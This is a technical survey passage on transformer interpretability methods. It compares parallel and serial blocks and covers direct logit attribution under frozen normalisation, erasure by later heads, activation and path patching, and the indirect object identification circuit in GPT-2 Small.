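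The parallel design removes only one direct connection per layer, the one from attention to the MLP beside it. A 32-layer serial model has 64 attention and MLP sublayers, which form 2,016 pairs in which the later sublayer receives the earlier one's output directly. The parallel model keeps 1,984 of these pairs. Counting only paths that pass through at most two sublayers, the serial model has 2,081 and the parallel model has 2,049. The factor of 10,000 between their total path counts comes almost entirely from longer paths, which can include many different combinations of the missing connections.

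The ratio also depends on how finely we divide the model. If we count each of the 32 heads per layer separately, a serial layer has 66 routes and a parallel layer has 34, so the ratio over 32 layers is more than a billion. The count treats all paths alike, however little they contribute. The smaller total is not much of a practical advantage, because no one can inspect even $10^{15}$ paths one at a time.

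### Do parallel blocks make a model harder to read?

In a parallel block, the model computes the attention and MLP outputs as two separate vectors before adding them, so an analyst can record each one.

Some questions are easier to answer in a parallel block because its MLP doesn't read the output of the attention heads in the same layer. When a neuron activates, those heads can't be the cause. In the last layer, no MLP comes after the heads, so removing a head can change the logits only through the head's own term and the final normalisation scale. In a serial model, this is true of the last MLP but not of the heads before it, because their output also feeds into that MLP.

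One difficulty is that a parallel block has no intermediate state. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts 29 points in GPT-J where a researcher can read the stream, one after the embedding and one after each of the 28 layers. A serial model of the same depth would have 57, because its stream can also be read between attention and the MLP in each layer.

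A method that reads only the stream, such as a probe (a small classifier trained on internal states), therefore can't show whether attention or the MLP supplied the information it finds. In a serial model, researchers could find out by reading the stream between attention and the MLP, but many don't. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reads the stream only after complete layers, in serial Llama as well as in GPT-J and Pythia. In a parallel model, researchers can separate the two contributions by recording the outputs of attention and the MLP instead.

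Attention and the MLP in a parallel block also can't correct each other within a layer. In a serial block, the MLP can cancel or amplify what attention has just written. Such responses do occur, since McGrath and colleagues found that later MLP layers react to a missing attention output. In a parallel model, the earliest possible response comes one layer later. This delay follows from the equations, but we can't infer from it whether parallel models compensate less overall, since they have many later layers in which to do it.

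Software that folds a shared norm must put its gain into the MLP's input weights as well as attention's query, key and value weights. If the software folds the gain into attention alone and then deletes it, every neuron in the layer receives the wrong input. This risk follows from the equations, not from a reported failure.

Methods designed for serial models can also include connections that parallel models don't have, and there is at least one published case of this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits in five Pythia models. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour, in this case copying a token from earlier in the text. The method used, ACDC, starts from a graph of all possible connections and removes those that barely affect the output. The equations imply that, for a parallel model,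 this graph should contain no connections from attention to the MLP in the same layer.

Such tools often rebuild a component's input by adding up the outputs of everything the graph places before it, so a wrong graph can produce a wrong input. In the one-number example above, a tool that assumed a serial block would give the parallel MLP an input of 3 instead of 1, and its copy of the model would be wrong before it had removed anything.

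Makou and colleagues also found that circuit scores can depend heavily on which connections are kept. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only those ACDC had selected, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The same mistake can go unnoticed when a tool calculates scores without rebuilding the model's computation. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for attention heads that activate neurons promoting a particular next word. They took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights, for all heads in the neuron's layer or earlier. Including heads in the neuron's own layer is right for GPT-2, but they did the same for two Pythia models, where a head can't influence a neuron in its own layer even if their dot product is large.

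Only a small share of the scores is affected. Neo and colleagues studied neurons in the last three of Pythia-160M's 12 layers and the last four of Pythia-1.4B's 24. For each neuron, 8% to 10% of the head scores are spurious in the smaller model and 4% to 5% in the larger one. It is unclear how many of these heads scored high enough to enter the analysis. They also tested the link between heads and predictions by switching heads off, but the results they reported are for three sizes of GPT-2, where the rule is correct.

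### Results from GPT-J and Pythia

The most detailed evidence comes from research on where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a serial model. They added noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

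Their editing method, ROME, changes a fact by altering the output weights of one such MLP layer. It treats these weights as a lookup table. The key is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and the value is the vector that the MLP should write in response. The type of block affects how the model computes the key. With $h$ for the stream entering the layer, $a$ for attention's output and $\phi$ for the neurons' nonlinear function,

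$$k_{\text{serial}} = \phi(W_{\text{in}} N(h + a)), \qquad k_{\text{parallel}} = \phi(W_{\text{in}} N(h))$$

A parallel MLP can therefore look up a subject only by what earlier layers have gathered about it.

Meng and colleagues noted in a footnote that their methods also apply to parallel models, and their results support this. They edited models to replace true facts with false ones, then scored each method out of 100 on whether the edit worked, carried over to rephrased prompts and left facts about similar subjects unchanged. ROME scored 91.5 on GPT-J, which has parallel blocks, and 89.2 on GPT-2 XL, which doesn't. This is evidence that ROME also works with parallel blocks, but not that they are easier to edit, because GPT-J also has four times as many parameters.

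Much of the same team then developed MEMIT, which spreads thousands of edits over several MLP layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents its equations in parallel form from the start. To choose which layers of GPT-J to edit, the team repeated the restoration experiment on 501 facts while holding either the MLP or the attention outputs at the subject's last token in their noisy state. Holding the MLP outputs fixed greatly reduced the benefit of restoring earlier states, up to about layer 8, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The team therefore edited layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 edits, the combined score rose from 22.4 to 85.8 for GPT-J and from 23.7 to 82.0 for GPT-NeoX-20B.

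The pattern in GPT-J resembled the one in GPT-2 XL, except that attention in GPT-J's earliest layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token. According to the MEMIT paper, the model probably uses these layers to recognise names that span several tokens. The parallel design might contribute, since attention has to assemble a name at least one layer before an MLP can look it up. But the two models also differ in size and training data, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

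Work on other tasks has also treated attention and MLP outputs separately in parallel models without obvious problems. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) measures the total and direct effects of individual MLP layers in GPT-J. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers achieved 95% of the effect of patching all of them, and from layer 19 onwards, more of the MLPs' output acted directly on the answer's logits.

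In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models a statement that contradicts a known fact, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. To see what favoured "Google" over "Apple", they multiplied each attention and MLP output by the unembedding matrix. Their equations describe serial blocks, although one of their models, Pythia-6.9B, runs attention and MLP in parallel. The mismatch doesn't affect this calculation, because it uses only each component's output, not its input.

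*Competition of Mechanisms* also tested some of the heads that favoured the true answer. These heads lower the logit of the word they attend to, so the test multiplied their attention to the false answer by five. Changing two attention weights in GPT-2 Small raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%, and changing three in Pythia raised it from 30% to about the same level. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), separates attention and MLP contributions in the same way in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

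Other researchers give the difference even less attention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) mentions in one parenthesis that GPT-J runs attention and MLP in parallel, then uses the same notation for all its models. Sharing the notation seems reasonable for methods that replace a component's output and let the rest of the model recompute, because the model's own computation then determines which components can affect which others.

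Comparisons between existing models can't isolate the effect of parallel blocks, because the models also differ in training data, tokeniser and normalisation. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that, at the layers it examines, the norm of the residual stream is 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia, which use parallel blocks, than in Llama, which uses sequential ones. The parallel design may not be the cause of this difference. Raw dot products with the stream are not comparable across these models until we divide them by the normalisation scale.

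Stolfo and colleagues found that the normalisation scale explained much less of the effect of entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma than in GPT-2, LLaMA2 and Phi-2. Pythia and Phi-2 have parallel blocks and the other three models have serial ones, so each group contains both designs and block design alone can't explain the gap. To measure the effect of block design, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with each design and compare their attributions, which none of these studies did.

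## Direct logit attribution with a frozen normalisation scale

Serial and parallel models both end with a normalisation and the unembedding. Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the final normalisation scale from the model's forward pass on a prompt, treats it as a constant, and calculates each component's contribution to a logit. It needs only that one pass and some dot products, so researchers often try it first.

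### The procedure

For a model with LayerNorm, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save the final normalisation scale and every component's output at the position of the prediction.
2. Subtract from each output the mean of its own entries. (RMSNorm doesn't need this step.)
3. Divide each output by the saved scale.
4. Multiply it entry by entry by the final gain.
5. Take its dot product with a token's unembedding vector, or with the difference between two tokens' vectors to see what favoured one over the other.

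Write $u_w$ for the original unembedding vector, before any folding, and $\mu(o_c)$ for the mean of the entries of $o_c$. The score of component $c$ for token $w$ is then

$$s_c(w) = u_w \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{o_c - \mu(o_c)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(w) = \sum_c s_c(w) + u_w \cdot \beta$$

Apart from biases, the scores add up because every step is linear once $\sigma$ is a constant. Besides the final $\beta$, attention and MLP layers often have output biases that belong to no particular head or neuron, so the scores of a layer's heads don't quite add up to the layer's score. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, part of the documentation for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, lists these accumulated biases as a separate item.

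Suppose a model has RMSNorm with a gain of 1, and three components write $a = (3, 0)$, $b = (1, 2)$ and $c = (0, 2)$ to the residual stream. The token's unembedding vector is $(1, 0)$. The final stream is $(4, 4)$, its scale is $\sqrt{(16 + 16)/2} = 4$, and the logit is 4/4 = 1. With the scale frozen at 4, the scores are 3/4 = 0.75 for $a$, 1/4 = 0.25 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, which sum to the logit.

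TransformerLens applies the saved scale of the whole stream to every part of it, because normalising each output by its own scale would give the wrong scores. They would be 1.414, 0.632 and 0, which total about 2.05 for a logit of 1, and a component's score would no longer depend on the length of its output vector.

Unlike a logit difference, a score for a single token includes whatever the component adds equally to all logits. To remove this shared part, McGrath and colleagues first subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) does the equivalent by subtracting the average unembedding vector.

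### Where the method comes from

DLA grew out of the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In an example from TransformerLens, a tiny eight-layer model is given the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". At the embedding, 4,442 tokens have a higher logit than "road". The number is 78 before the seventh layer, 387 before the eighth and 6 after it.

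The logit lens computes logits from the running total, while DLA computes them from what each component adds to it. If both use the same frozen scale, each component changes the lens's logit by exactly its DLA score. But the lens often normalises each intermediate stream by its own scale. In the three-write example, the logit would then be 1.414 after $a$, 1.265 after $b$ and 1 after $c$, so $b$ would appear to lower the logit by 0.149 instead of raising it by 0.25.

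*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, where it failed to produce plausible predictions from intermediate layers. One problem is that different layers may represent the same feature differently. DLA partly avoids this because it measures what a component's output adds to the final stream, which the unembedding does read. It doesn't show how the layers in between use that output. Oskin tried to predict how strongly one mid-layer component drives another. Describing the first component's output through the unembedding gave a correlation of −0.02, while describing both components in terms suited to the later one's layer gave 0.28.

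### Letting the scale change

The frozen scale is computed from the complete stream, so deleting a component's output would change the scale and therefore every other contribution. The table shows the results of deleting each of the three writes in turn and recomputing the scale.

| Deleted write | Frozen-scale score | Remaining stream | New scale | New logit | Effect of the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
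| $a = (3, 0)$ | 0.75 | (1, 4) | 2.915 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| $b = (1, 2)$ | 0.25 | (3, 2) | 2.550 | 1.177 | −0.177 |
| $c = (0, 2)$ | 0 | (4, 2) | 3.162 | 1.265 | −0.265 |
| Sum | 1 | | | | 0.215 |

The effect is the original logit, which is 1, minus the new logit. By this measure, $b$ lowers the logit even though its frozen-scale score is positive, and $c$ lowers it the most even though its score is zero.

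Adding $b$ to $a$ and $c$ shows why $b$ changes sign. The stream's dot product with the unembedding vector rises from 3 to 4, a factor of 1.33, but the scale rises from 2.55 to 4, a factor of 1.57, so the logit falls by 15%. A component raises a positive logit only if it multiplies the dot product by a larger factor than it multiplies the scale.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses the same split on trained two-layer models. It measures the factor by which a second, agreeing piece of evidence multiplies the model's log-odds, then separately reports the part of this factor that comes from the writes and the part that comes from the scale.

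The gap between the two measures has a simple formula. If $r$ is the original scale and $r_{-c}$ is the scale after deleting component $c$, then

$$\text{effect}_c = s_c - \frac{u \cdot (x - o_c)}{r}\left(\frac{r}{r_{-c}} - 1\right)$$

The fraction is the total frozen-scale score of all the other components, and the bracket is the proportion by which the deletion magnifies them. For $b$, the others score 0.75 and the deletion magnifies them by 57%, so we subtract 0.427 from 0.25 and get −0.177. A frozen-scale score is accurate if the component hardly changes the stream's length, or if the other components' scores sum to nearly zero for the chosen token or pair of tokens. A large offset shared by all logits widens the gap between the frozen-scale score and the effect of deletion for a single logit, but it cancels in the difference between two logits.

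The frozen-scale scores explain the original calculation by showing how the logit of 1 that the model computed divides among the writes. The deletion effects show what the logit would have been without one write, if the other two stayed the same, so they are the numbers to use when deciding which component to remove. They need not sum to the logit, because each one comes from a different altered stream.

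Researchers disagree about whether to hold the normalisation scale fixed when defining a component's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues hold it fixed, along with the other components' outputs, and show that zeroing a layer's output then lowers the logit by exactly its DLA score. Baroni and colleagues also fix the other components' outputs, but they treat the scale as part of the function that turns the residual stream into logits. They therefore let it change, which makes DLA only an approximation of the direct effect. Their definition is closer to a real intervention, since a running model always recomputes its scale.

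### How large the error is in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated each head's DLA score for the correct next token. For the true direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised the result again and recorded the change in the logit. They compared the two with the normalised mean absolute error:

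$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{\text{average of } |\text{DLA} - \text{direct effect}|}{\text{average of } |\text{direct effect}|} \times 100\%$$

For the three writes, the average error is 0.262 and the average effect is 0.366, so the NMAE is 71%. A perfect method would get 0%, and giving every head a score of zero would get 100%.

The error was 49% in GPT-2 Small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and 58% after ordinary fine-tuning (39% to 75%). The intervals overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning made DLA worse. In a copy fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was 0%, as expected, because the two calculations are identical when the divisor is constant. This confirms that normalisation causes the whole discrepancy.

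The 49% error is one average divided by another, so a few heads with large errors can dominate it, and it does not mean that each head's score is wrong by half. Baroni and colleagues chose this metric over an average of individual ratios because they saw no consistent proportion between a head's error and its effect. The metric also doesn't show how many scores have the wrong sign or whether the ranking of heads changes. The test covered single logits in one small model, whereas many studies use logit differences, for which the formula above allows a much smaller error. Still, an average error of this size is too large to assume, without checking, that a frozen-scale score matches the effect of deleting the head.

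A first-order approximation of normalisation differs from a frozen scale because the Jacobian has a second term, for the rescaling of the rest of the stream. With that term included, the scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ would sum to zero. Some researchers justify leaving out normalisation by saying that it is nearly linear. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, omits it from a short derivation because a first-order approximation fits it well. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts with the Jacobian and explicitly replaces it with the identity matrix, which drops both the rescaling term and the division by the scale.

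Skipping the division by the normalisation scale doesn't change the ranking of heads at one position, but it gives positions with larger residual stream norms more weight when scores are averaged across positions or prompts.

### Effects through later components

Even in a model without normalisation, DLA would miss any effect a component has through later ones. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined why language models write the wrong sign in mathematical problems. In a Gemma model, some late attention heads had a DLA score of zero for the choice of sign, yet removing them changed how strongly the model preferred the sign it had written. The paper attributes this to MLP layers that read the heads' output. Keeping only heads with high DLA scores would have excluded these heads, so the study tested every head by removing it.

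A component's frozen-scale score can have the opposite sign to its effect on a change passing through it. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) calculated these scores for the layers of two models and also measured how each layer transmitted a small change to the output. The two measures had opposite signs for one MLP layer in Qwen2.5 and one attention layer in Llama 3.2. Neither result is wrong, because the measures are different quantities, but frozen-scale scores should not be used to predict how a layer transmits a change.

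DLA scores sometimes agree with the results of interventions. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used DLA on a model that fills in Sudoku grids and found heads that specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes. DLA suggested that one head, which covers three columns, lowers the logits of digits already present in a column, and a separate experiment confirmed this. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the logit gap between present and absent digits changed by 1.43 in the head's columns and by −0.17 in a control region.

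Several recent papers also use the method this way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their direct scores, then removes or replaces groups of them, and warns that the scores may not add up to the intervention's effect. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports fixed-scale DLA alongside the accuracy lost when an attention layer's output is replaced by its average.

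### Outputs that later components erase

DLA projects a component's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. But a later component may cancel most of that output by writing its negative into the stream before the unembedding. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this cancellation in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They call it memory management because they hypothesise that the model clears old information out of the stream to make room for new information.

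To track how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell almost to 0 at the attention step of the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of the first head's output.

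The six erasing heads were responding to the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from their value inputs, the ratio after the third attention layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The same pattern appeared in the logits. Over 30 text samples, each unit that the first head appeared to add to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens came with a reduction of about 0.61 from the six heads.

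The team then wrote four prompts on which DLA would give a false impression. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. The first-layer head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text, and the later heads remove most of that push. Its high score for "bottom" therefore makes it look as if it helped to work out the answer. When the researchers fed this head the internal inputs from 300 unrelated texts, its score barely changed. The same swap strongly affected four other high-scoring heads, as we would expect of heads that use the prompt.

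The scores in these cases still sum to the correct logit, because the erasing heads' negative scores offset the first head's positive one. The error comes from interpreting one score alone. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution to the logits cancels out, and checking the result with activation patching, which replaces internal activations and measures the change in output.

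Their example concerns one head in one small model, but erasure also occurs elsewhere. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, when the attention output at layer 23 of 32 was removed, nearly all of the response came from late MLP layers erasing less. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third. DLA scores are therefore most suspect for early components.

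Cancellation also affects how many components seem to matter. Oskin scored individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models, leaving out the Pythia family because it uses parallel blocks. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Between 3,000 and 200,000 components per prediction are needed to cover most of the absolute total, but in the main 12-layer model only 53 are needed to reach 90% of the net total.

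Part of this drop follows from the definition. If three components score 5, 4 and −8, the net is 1. The first score is already five times that, so the −8 is never counted. An experiment on the main model gives stronger evidence. Oskin kept an average of eight components at the position of the prediction, set all the others there to zero and let the eight recompute their outputs. The model still produced the same token. With eight random components instead, it never did so in 115 predictions. This test doesn't rely on a frozen scale, since the model recomputes its normalisation as it runs.

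### Dividing the logit among input tokens

The same frozen-scale calculation can assign credit to the words in a prompt, because a head's score splits into one part per position it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these parts separately for a chatbot's system instructions and the user's message to compare how much each contributed to the next token.

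In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues used their exact split of LayerNorm for this purpose on BERT and RoBERTa. Within a single attention block, they wrote the new vector at a position as a sum of transformed vectors, one for each input position, plus a bias. The attention weights and the scale take their values from the actual run, so the split describes only that run. Removing an input token would change both the scale and the attention weights, so the split doesn't predict what would happen without that token.

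Kobayashi and colleagues measured each part by its length, not by its effect on a logit. After division by 4, the three writes have lengths of 0.75, 0.56 and 0.5. By length, $c$ gets two thirds as much credit as $a$, although its score for the chosen token is zero. Length suits their question of how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. This share averaged 19% in BERT-base, with a range from 1% to 61%. The average fell with model size, from 37% in the smallest BERT to 15% in the largest.

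Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adapted the split to pre-normalised language models and measured each part by its effect on a logit. Leaving out biases, the contribution of position $j$ through attention layer $l$ to the logit of $w$, predicted at position $t$, is

$$\Delta^{l}_{j}(w) = u_w \cdot \sum_h A^{l,h}_{t,j}\, W^{l,h}_{OV} L^{l}_{j}\, x^{l-1}_{j}$$

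Here $A^{l,h}_{t,j}$ is the observed attention weight of head $h$, and $x^{l-1}_j$ is the stream entering the layer. The matrix $L^l_j$ combines centring, division by the observed scale, and multiplication by the gain, so the method freezes a separate scale for every position in every layer. The equations apply the unembedding to the final stream without the last normalisation.

Earlier attention layers mix other tokens into each position, so adding up these contributions over layers does not give the contribution of each input token. The full method, ALTI-Logit, estimates what fraction of each position's vector came from each input token by multiplying the mixing fractions of all earlier layers. In the paper's illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 5 + 1 = 6.

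These fractions are rougher than the split within one layer. They divide a position's contribution among its ingredients in proportion to their share of the vector, but a head might use only one of them. The MLP layers' contributions to the logit are also counted separately, so the amounts credited to the input words don't add up to the full logit.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether ALTI-Logit gives the most credit to the words that determine correct grammar, such as "report" in "A report about the Impressionists has". They ranked the words in each sentence by credit and scored how high the relevant word came, with 1 meaning that it always came first. On GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit beat all three alternatives, two based on gradients and one on deleting words, in 12 of 14 datasets. In one set of sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.80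 for the version without mixing and 0.62 for the best alternative. A gradient method did better in the other two datasets, and on sentences that depend on the word "even", ALTI-Logit scored 0.42, below the 0.60 expected from a random ranking.

These scores measure agreement with English grammar, and a model could choose the right verb in some other way, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the method describes the model's own calculation. A translation experiment has a similar limit because it used human annotations as the standard. Matching German words with English ones by their logit contributions gave an error rate of 26%, compared with 49% for attention weights. The paper recommends the method for debugging, alongside other methods.

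*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extended ALTI-Logit to Llama models by replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm in the equations and allowing for heads that share keys and values. The extended method still treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants.

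## Measuring a component's effect by patching activations

Activation patching measures an internal activation's total effect on the output, including its effect through later components, which direct logit attribution leaves out. The researcher replaces the activation with its value from another prompt, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in the output. This does not require assuming a fixed normalisation scale, but the result depends on the replacement value, and later components often compensate for part of the change.

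### The procedure

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains the method with two prompts for GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
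2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. Every later step, including normalisation, runs as usual.
4. Record the metric again. The closer it comes to its value on the clean prompt, the more of the relevant information the activation holds.

The experimenter then repeats steps 3 and 4 for each activation of interest. When Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position, only patches at the giver's name mattered in early layers, and only patches at the last token mattered in late layers. The switch happened in layers 7 and 8. These results show where the model holds the information that differs between the prompts, but not what the model computes from that information.

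Patching an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the model needs the clean activation, while patching in the other direction tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one fixes a corrupted run, but corrupting one does no harm to a clean run.

Neither test can detect anything the two prompts have in common. Both prompts call for a name, for example, so comparing them can't show how the model determines that a name should come next. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it contains a random name in place of the right one, the experiment measures how the model chooses between the right name and a random one.

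A single pair of prompts can also give misleading results. In Nanda's example, the bias of the final LayerNorm favours "John" by about 1 logit regardless of the prompt. This is a third of the total difference. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped cancels this effect.

Each patch requires one forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. A gradient approximation estimates all of these effects with about as much compute as four forward passes.

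### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

To remove a component's contribution, researchers can set its output to zero (zero ablation), to its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or to its value on a randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation). Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because later components may rely on a component's typical output as a constant, and zero ablation gave noisy results.

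These replacements also change the normalisation scale by different amounts. In the earlier example, three components write $a = (3, 0)$, $b = (1, 2)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, the unembedding vector is (1, 0), the scale is 4 and the logit is 1. Suppose $b$ averages (0, 1) over many prompts and is (0, 2) on the randomly drawn prompt. All three replacements remove $b$'s contribution along the unembedding vector, so each would lower the logit by 0.25 if the scale were frozen. The table shows the results when the model recomputes the scale.

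| Replacement for $b$ | Stream | Scale | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0) | (3, 2) | 2.550 | 1.177 | +0.177 |
| Mean: (0, 1) | (3, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Resampled: (0, 2) | (3, 4) | 3.536 | 0.849 | −0.151 |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head on a million tokens of text and examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct next token. The scale fell on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's contribution was positive. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

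Rushing and Nanda suggest that the normalisation scale falls because components often write in similar directions, especially when several promote the same token. Removing one of them shortens the residual stream vector, and patching in its output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length.

### Path patching and the choice of scale

Patching a head's output changes what every later component reads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models, changes the input of only one receiver, such as another head's queries. This isolates a single connection, or edge. Their version takes four forward passes:

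1. Run the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Do the same for a new prompt.
3. Run the original prompt with the sending head's output from the new prompt, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Save the value that the receiver computes.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the saved value. Everything after it recomputes.

The third pass recomputes MLPs and LayerNorms, so a "direct" path in this method can still run through MLPs. *Observable Propagation* (2023) uses a narrower version that replaces only the sender's own term in the receiver's input. This replacement can be repeated along a chain of components.

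Both versions require choosing whether to recompute or freeze the normalisation scale at the receiver. If we recompute it, the measured effect includes the rescaling of everything else the receiver reads, not just the edge's own contribution. If we freeze it, the changes from different senders add up exactly in the receiver's normalised input, but the running model would never produce that input. In the resampled row of the table, the edge from $b$ to the logit has an effect of −0.151 with a recomputed scale and −0.25 with a frozen one.

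Recomputing the scale is also somewhat artificial. A head's queries, keys and values normally share one scale at each position, but patching only the queries gives them a different scale from the keys and values. Wang and colleagues recomputed the scale, while McGrath and colleagues froze it when measuring direct effects on the logits. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) lists the frozen scale and the mixing of activations from two prompts as possible causes of discrepancies in its measurements.

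The available edges depend on the block design:

| Edge | Serial block | Parallel block |
|---|---|---|
| Head to the MLP in its own layer | Yes | No |
| Head to another head in its own layer | No | No |
| MLP to a head in its own layer | No | No |
| Head or MLP to any later layer or the logits | Yes | Yes |

A serial model with GPT-2 Small's 12 layers of 12 heads has 32,491 edges, counting queries, keys and values as separate receivers and including edges from the embedding and to the logits. A parallel model of the same size has 144 fewer, one for each head. A last-layer head in a parallel model has only one outgoing edge, to the logits, so path patching and ordinary activation patching give the same result for that head if both recompute the scale.

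### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates and took the replacement activations from matching sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the logits, then for heads with a strong direct effect on those heads, and so on back through the model.

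Three heads, called "name movers", pushed the output strongly towards the correct name. They attend to a name and copy it. To check the copying, the researchers passed the vectors of various names through each head's output-value matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next question was what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries identified four heads that attend mainly to the second "John". When the researchers patched these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. Further steps back led to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads:

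| Type of head | Number | Edge that revealed them |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | To the logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | To the logits, lowering the correct name |
| S-inhibition | 4 | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Induction | 4 | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous-token | 2 | To the induction heads' keys |
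| Backup name mover | 8 | To the logits, after removal of the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that kept or reversed the position and kept, randomised or reversed the name. They scored each signal as 1 if kept, 0 if randomised and −1 if reversed. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, so position had the larger effect.

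When the researchers replaced all heads outside the circuit with their averages, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. This alone is weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should still behave alike if the circuit is complete. Removing random sets of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task when all MLPs after the first are removed.

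The circuit helped to predict a mistake. It depends on finding the repeated name, so a prompt that repeats both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle raised the share of cases in which the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. With an added sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backups took over, and the negative name movers also pushed the output away from the correct name less, with one starting to push towards it. This kind of compensation is called self-repair.

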